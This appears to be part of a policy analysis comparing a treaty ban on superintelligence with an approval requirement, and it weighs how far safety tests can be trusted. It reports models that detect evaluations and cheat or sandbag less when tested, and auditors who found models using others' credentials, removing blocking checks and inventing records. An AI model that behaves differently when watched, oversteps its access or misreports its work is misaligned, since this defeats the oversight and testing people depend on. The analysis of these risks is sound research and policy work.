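A body that chose projects by lottery would approve safe and unsafe ones at the same rate. If 90% of projects were safe, its limit would be 9, whatever that rate was. A body that approves half of the unsafe projects has a limit of 14.4, so it is not much better than a lottery.

People who think an unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone put *L* very high. If *L* is a thousand times *B*, the body may approve no more than 0.72% of unsafe projects, and if it is a million times *B*, no more than about one in 139,000. The limit is less strict if an unsafe system causes a catastrophe only some of the time, because the expected loss is smaller. At a one-in-ten chance, it is a tenth of *L*.

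But the calculation also assumes that a ban would eliminate the benefit of every safe system, when a ban might only delay that benefit. If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, the limit in the first example falls from 72*B* to 7.2*B*. The calculation also leaves out secret projects, which could cause a catastrophe under either clause.

The chance that the body has approved at least one unsafe system grows with each approval. In the first example, where one in 73 approved projects is unsafe, that chance reaches 50% after fifty approvals. If the body approves half of the unsafe projects, the chance reaches 50% after about ten.

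### Models that recognise a test

Nobody can measure *β* for superintelligence, because there are no such systems to test. The available evidence concerns today's models, which increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, it can lead a model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or to behave more honestly and cooperatively during a test than it would in ordinary use.

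Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often distinguish a test from real use. They built a tool that measures how well a model does this and how easily models spot a particular test. Chinese models had shown almost no such ability, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. A few months later, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being tested, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore have the same problem with each other's models.

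*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside firm that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. An approving body could also decline to assess such a model and refuse permission, but if every new model recognised tests, the approval requirement would amount to a ban.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states and found that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company does little to estimate whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

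*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one estimate from a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task that tempts it to cheat, the model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition hardly changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

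These figures show how test awareness could affect *β*. Suppose inspectors run a test ten times and refuse any model that cheats once. A model that cheats in 34% of runs has a 1.6% chance of passing (0.66¹⁰). If it recognises the test and cheats in only 7% of runs, its chance is 48% (0.93¹⁰). If all unsafe models behaved like this, and 90% of projects were safe, the limit on *L* would fall from about 460*B* to about 15*B*. The inspectors could offset this by running the test nearly sixty times instead of ten, but no number of runs would catch a model that always behaved well when it recognised the test.

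Better training can have the same effect on test results. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against covert misbehaviour before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also showed that recognising tests made the models misbehave less, so part of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

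### Evidence that tests still work

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. They respected the warnings 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

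An approving body that relied on such a test would refuse too many safe models. In the calculation above, this error is less serious than approving dangerous ones. With 90% of projects safe and *β* at 10%, raising *α* from 20% to 60% halves the limit from 72 to 36, while raising *β* from 10% to 50% divides it by five.

Models also differ widely in test results. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A regulator could reasonably refuse a model that scored 62.8%. A score of 0.8% is harder to interpret, since a model that recognises the test might score the same.

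Searching for faults can reveal more than running a fixed test. OpenAI gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that the auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. These audits are a good way to show that a model is unsafe, but if they find no faults, the model may be safe or the auditors may have missed something.

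Tests of dangerous skills have the same limitation. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack. The institute had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If a treaty forbade models with a certain skill, passing such a test could prove a violation, but failing it could not prove compliance.

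Some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that releasing models gradually makes them safer. Gradual release works when the developer can recover from the failure, but a body that must approve a training run before it starts can't observe the finished model in use.

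Outside reviewers may soon know more, because in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. One of them will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will have six people there for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether OpenAI would notice such behaviour. OpenAI can remove confidential details from Apollo's reports but may not suppress a finding for being unfavourable.

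In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. An approving body would need at least that much access to every applicant.

Current tests can identify many bad models, so an approving body would do better than chance at judging models like today's. But it would err most often on capable models that recognise tests and adapt to them, which are the models a treaty is supposed to control. The evidence so far supports waiting to build superintelligence.

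### The benefits a ban gives up

Waiting also has a downside, which MIRI acknowledges when it lists beneficial AI capabilities among the things its agreement would give up. After Miotti wrote an article calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence, the magazine Persuasion published a reply arguing that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, for example, but it could also help scientists develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even one that protects against all such viruses. The reply makes the same argument about asteroids, climate change and famine.

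A ban on superintelligence would leave some of these benefits available. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models and allows exceptions for medical AI, so a laboratory could still get permission to train a model for vaccine design. But a specialised model might never find what a more capable general one would. If a ban delayed a cure for a common disease by ten years, millions of people might die who would otherwise have lived. Because nobody could identify these people, a ban is politically easier to keep than its harms alone would justify.

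Supporters of a ban can answer that attackers may move faster than defenders. MIRI argues that even if defences eventually prevail, there could be a period when AI can already attack critical systems but has not yet helped people secure them. A vaccine also takes time to make and distribute.

The reply in Persuasion opposes a ban but calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. This amounts to an approval requirement, though apparently a national one. It would depend on the same tests, so the author has to assume either that the tests are good enough or that mistakes would be tolerable.

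### Is the danger remote?

Other critics think the danger is far off or that supporters of a ban have misunderstood it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has compared rules against superhuman AI to rules written in 1925 for transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound.

LeCun thinks nearly all current projects are safe. If 99.9% of them were, and the approving body refused 20% of safe projects and approved 10% of unsafe ones, approval would be better than a ban as long as *L* was below about 8,000*B*. Someone with his view may see no need for an approving body either.

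In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi replies to critics who expect no superintelligence within a few years. He writes that any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development during that time. He is right about a ban that covers only projects likely to produce superintelligence. But MIRI's ban starts below the size of many existing models, so it would significantly restrict development from the first day, even if LeCun is right.

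An article in Persuasion disputes the reasoning behind the danger, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement about many different abilities, so saying that a machine has exceeded human intelligence means little. This is a problem for definitions that compare machines with people, but a ban can avoid it by naming a specific ability, as ControlAI's bill does with the ability to neutralise the armed forces.

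He also argues that programs have long helped to write better programs, and that improvement normally levels off. Most processes do level off, but improvement can continue far beyond human ability first, as it has in chess. The AI Security Institute is more worried about self-improvement than he is. It told the prime minister that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

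His third claim is that AI has become more transparent, because users can click on a chatbot's "thinking" and read its reasoning. Researchers do rely on those notes to find out whether models recognise tests. But as cheema points out, a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and then only a study of its internal states would reveal it.

### A temporary rule that may become permanent

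Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told supporters of the October 2025 statement that he would have kept quiet if they had called for never building superintelligence. He objected to waiting until it is proven safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. thezvi quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the safety condition was there to make the statement more acceptable to people like Ball.

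A ban might last until superintelligence is proven safe. If the research needed for that proof requires models close to superintelligence, the ban forbids the research, and the condition for ending the ban can never be met. thezvi argues that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that, as with most technologies, people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That standard would allow the ban to end, but somebody would have to decide what risk is acceptable.

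A reader of thezvi's article doubts that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had scientific consensus and public support at the start, and expects the ban to last "more or less forever". The comparison is not quite fair, since none of those technologies threatened to kill everyone, but the reader is right that a ban can outlast its reasons. Officials rarely lose their jobs for keeping an unnecessary ban, but could be responsible for a disaster if they lift a necessary one. An approving body has a similar bias towards refusal, but each applicant it refuses has a reason to complain.

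Ball also fears that only a global organisation with nearly unchecked power could enforce such a rule. MIRI concedes that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but replies that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Ball's concern also applies to approval requirements, because they need much the same inspections and let the approving body choose who may build.

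How long a ban should last depends on how hard alignment is. MIRI's researchers think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades. They also reject planning for a short pause in the hope that AI will soon do the alignment research itself, because the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might be too dangerous to use.

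### Two sets of lifting conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to last until two conditions are met. MIRI lists more conditions but leaves the details open.

| | October 2025 statement | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably" | An alignment field with years of success, and a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence |
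| Public support | Strong public buy-in | No condition |
| Other conditions | None | Controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious project under global monitoring; perhaps also measures on unemployment and concentrated power |
| Who decides | Not specified | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China |

To meet the statement's scientific condition, scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely. That depends on the developers' honesty and the pressure they are under, as well as on technique. A reliable alignment method would not be enough if companies were likely to skip it to save time.

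Neither text specifies how to recognise a consensus. Suppose 85% of surveyed researchers thought that superintelligence was safe to build, while 15% expected a disaster. Engineers would not let passengers board an aircraft if 15% of them expected it to crash. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count researchers at AI companies, who know the most about the systems but may own shares in their employers.

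Public buy-in might be easier to establish, for example through votes in national parliaments. thezvi cites the institute's own polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. MIRI's conditions don't include public buy-in, so two governments could lift the ban against the wishes of most people.

MIRI's conditions appear in the paper's description of the agreement but not in the agreement's articles. The preamble mentions preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but no article defines which conditions would have to change. The United States and China could therefore lift the ban before the conditions were met, or keep it after alignment researchers had met them all, and a tribunal could not rule that either decision was wrong.

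The conditions for ending a ban also affect what follows it. If governments simply lift the ban, every project may go ahead, safe or not. If 90% of projects are safe, lifting the ban is better than continuing it only if *L* is below 9*B*, the same limit as for the lottery. Improvements in safety tests during the ban would be wasted unless someone used the tests to stop unsafe projects. MIRI's condition of a globally monitored project would help with this. The Madrid Protocol similarly requires a binding legal regime before Antarctic mining can begin.

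### Does a ban turn into an approval requirement?

AI safety researchers debated this question on the forum LessWrong. Some favoured MIRI's agreement, while others wanted governments to first gain control over AI development and then let it continue slowly, as long as developers can present a credible safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

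Supporters of the slower path complained that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. A defender replied that the agreement creates an international body that can change the rules, and that this body could make its own judgement once developers had produced credible safety cases. He saw little sense in writing more detailed conditions now, because later decision-makers would be better informed.

One of the critics then argued that if the body starts approving AI development, the ban becomes the regime of controlled development that he had wanted from the start. The defender largely agreed. He wrote that MIRI's researchers do want people to build superintelligence eventually, and that he saw little difference between the plans except in their near-term goals.

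On the definitions used here, the critic is right about the later stage. Once a body routinely permits individual projects, the clause is an approval requirement, whatever the treaty calls it. But the two plans would still differ in the years before the first approval, and in the evidence needed to get one. The critic thinks it is enough to show control, meaning that people could contain a model even if it tried to misbehave. Supporters of a ban want evidence that the model would not try. Control may be easier to show with present methods, since nobody has to know the model's aims, but the evidence for it becomes less convincing as models get better at escaping.

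They also disagreed about research. The critic expects much faster progress on safety if researchers can experiment on the most capable models they can control and use them as assistants. He considers the loss of this research a major argument against MIRI's agreement. Another participant thought the problem was manageable under a ban, because a government safety team that needed more computing power could petition the international body. That body could have independent experts check the request and then build a data centre for the team.

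Another disagreement was about how long a ban could last. The critic had taken part in several war games of such a regime, and it often broke down. If a ban has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 40% chance of lasting thirty. At that rate, if safety research needs thirty years, the ban will probably collapse before the research is done. A slow programme of approved projects might finish sooner, but it would leave the parties with more capable models if the treaty collapsed.

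### Amendment and expiry

Governments can lawfully end a ban by amending the treaty, letting it expire or withdrawing from it. They can end an approval requirement in the same ways, but states that only want to carry out one project can seek approval for it instead.

Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. If fourteen of fifteen parties agree to lift a ban on superintelligence and Norway refuses, the fourteen no longer owe each other a duty not to build it, but they still owe that duty to Norway. Any of them that built a superintelligence would breach its duty to Norway, even though the other thirteen had agreed to lift the ban, so Norway in effect keeps a legal veto.

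MIRI's draft replaces this rule by letting the Executive Council alone adopt amendments. The council only has to send them to the other parties with an explanation. Norway, which would not be on the council, would be bound by stricter or looser rules even if it had opposed them, and its only alternative would be to withdraw. The council must also invite all parties to a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the agreement.

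The agreement has no expiry date, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which MIRI uses as a model, required a conference 25 years after it entered into force in 1970 to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. A majority of the parties could decide for everyone, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. An AI ban could copy this arrangement, which would force governments to review the evidence without letting any single government end the ban by blocking an extension.

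Giving a treaty unlimited duration provides only limited assurance that it will last. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

### Withdrawal and North Korea

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are, but the treaty doesn't require anyone to accept the explanation.

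North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear sites, it announced that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, soon after expelling the inspectors, it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many governments doubted that the withdrawal was valid, and the parties have never formally settled the question. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

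The withdrawal clause gave the other parties little protection. North Korea kept its reactor and the plutonium it had produced as a member, and the sanctions after its test did not make it give up its weapons. A country with an AI developer could similarly leave with trained models, experienced staff and chips it had acquired under the treaty.

MIRI's draft uses almost the same test for withdrawal as the NPT and, like the NPT, lets the departing state judge whether it has been met. The draft requires that state to give up its chips during the twelve-month notice period, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. If it kept 100,000 chips, it could complete about thirty training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. The requirement would still help the other parties, because a refusal would warn them early.

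The drafters suggest stronger measures that governments could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the treaty. New chips could also have locks that stop them from working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, a state that withdrew would lose the use of those chips within a month, unless its engineers broke the locks. The drafters doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

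These locks would make the chips subject to approval, even under a treaty that banned superintelligence outright. They would also make each member depend on its rivals for ordinary computing, since a shutdown would stop chips that run hospital software as well as those that train forbidden models. Governments that fear a hostile shutdown might refuse to join.

The two clauses also give states different reasons to leave. Under an approval requirement, a government might withdraw after the council refuses its project or approves a rival's, either of which it could call an extraordinary event. Under a ban, there would be no such decisions to object to, but a government that believed it had solved alignment could build lawfully only if the others agreed to change the treaty. It might withdraw instead, and the other parties would have to judge its claim that the system was safe with whatever tests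 they had.
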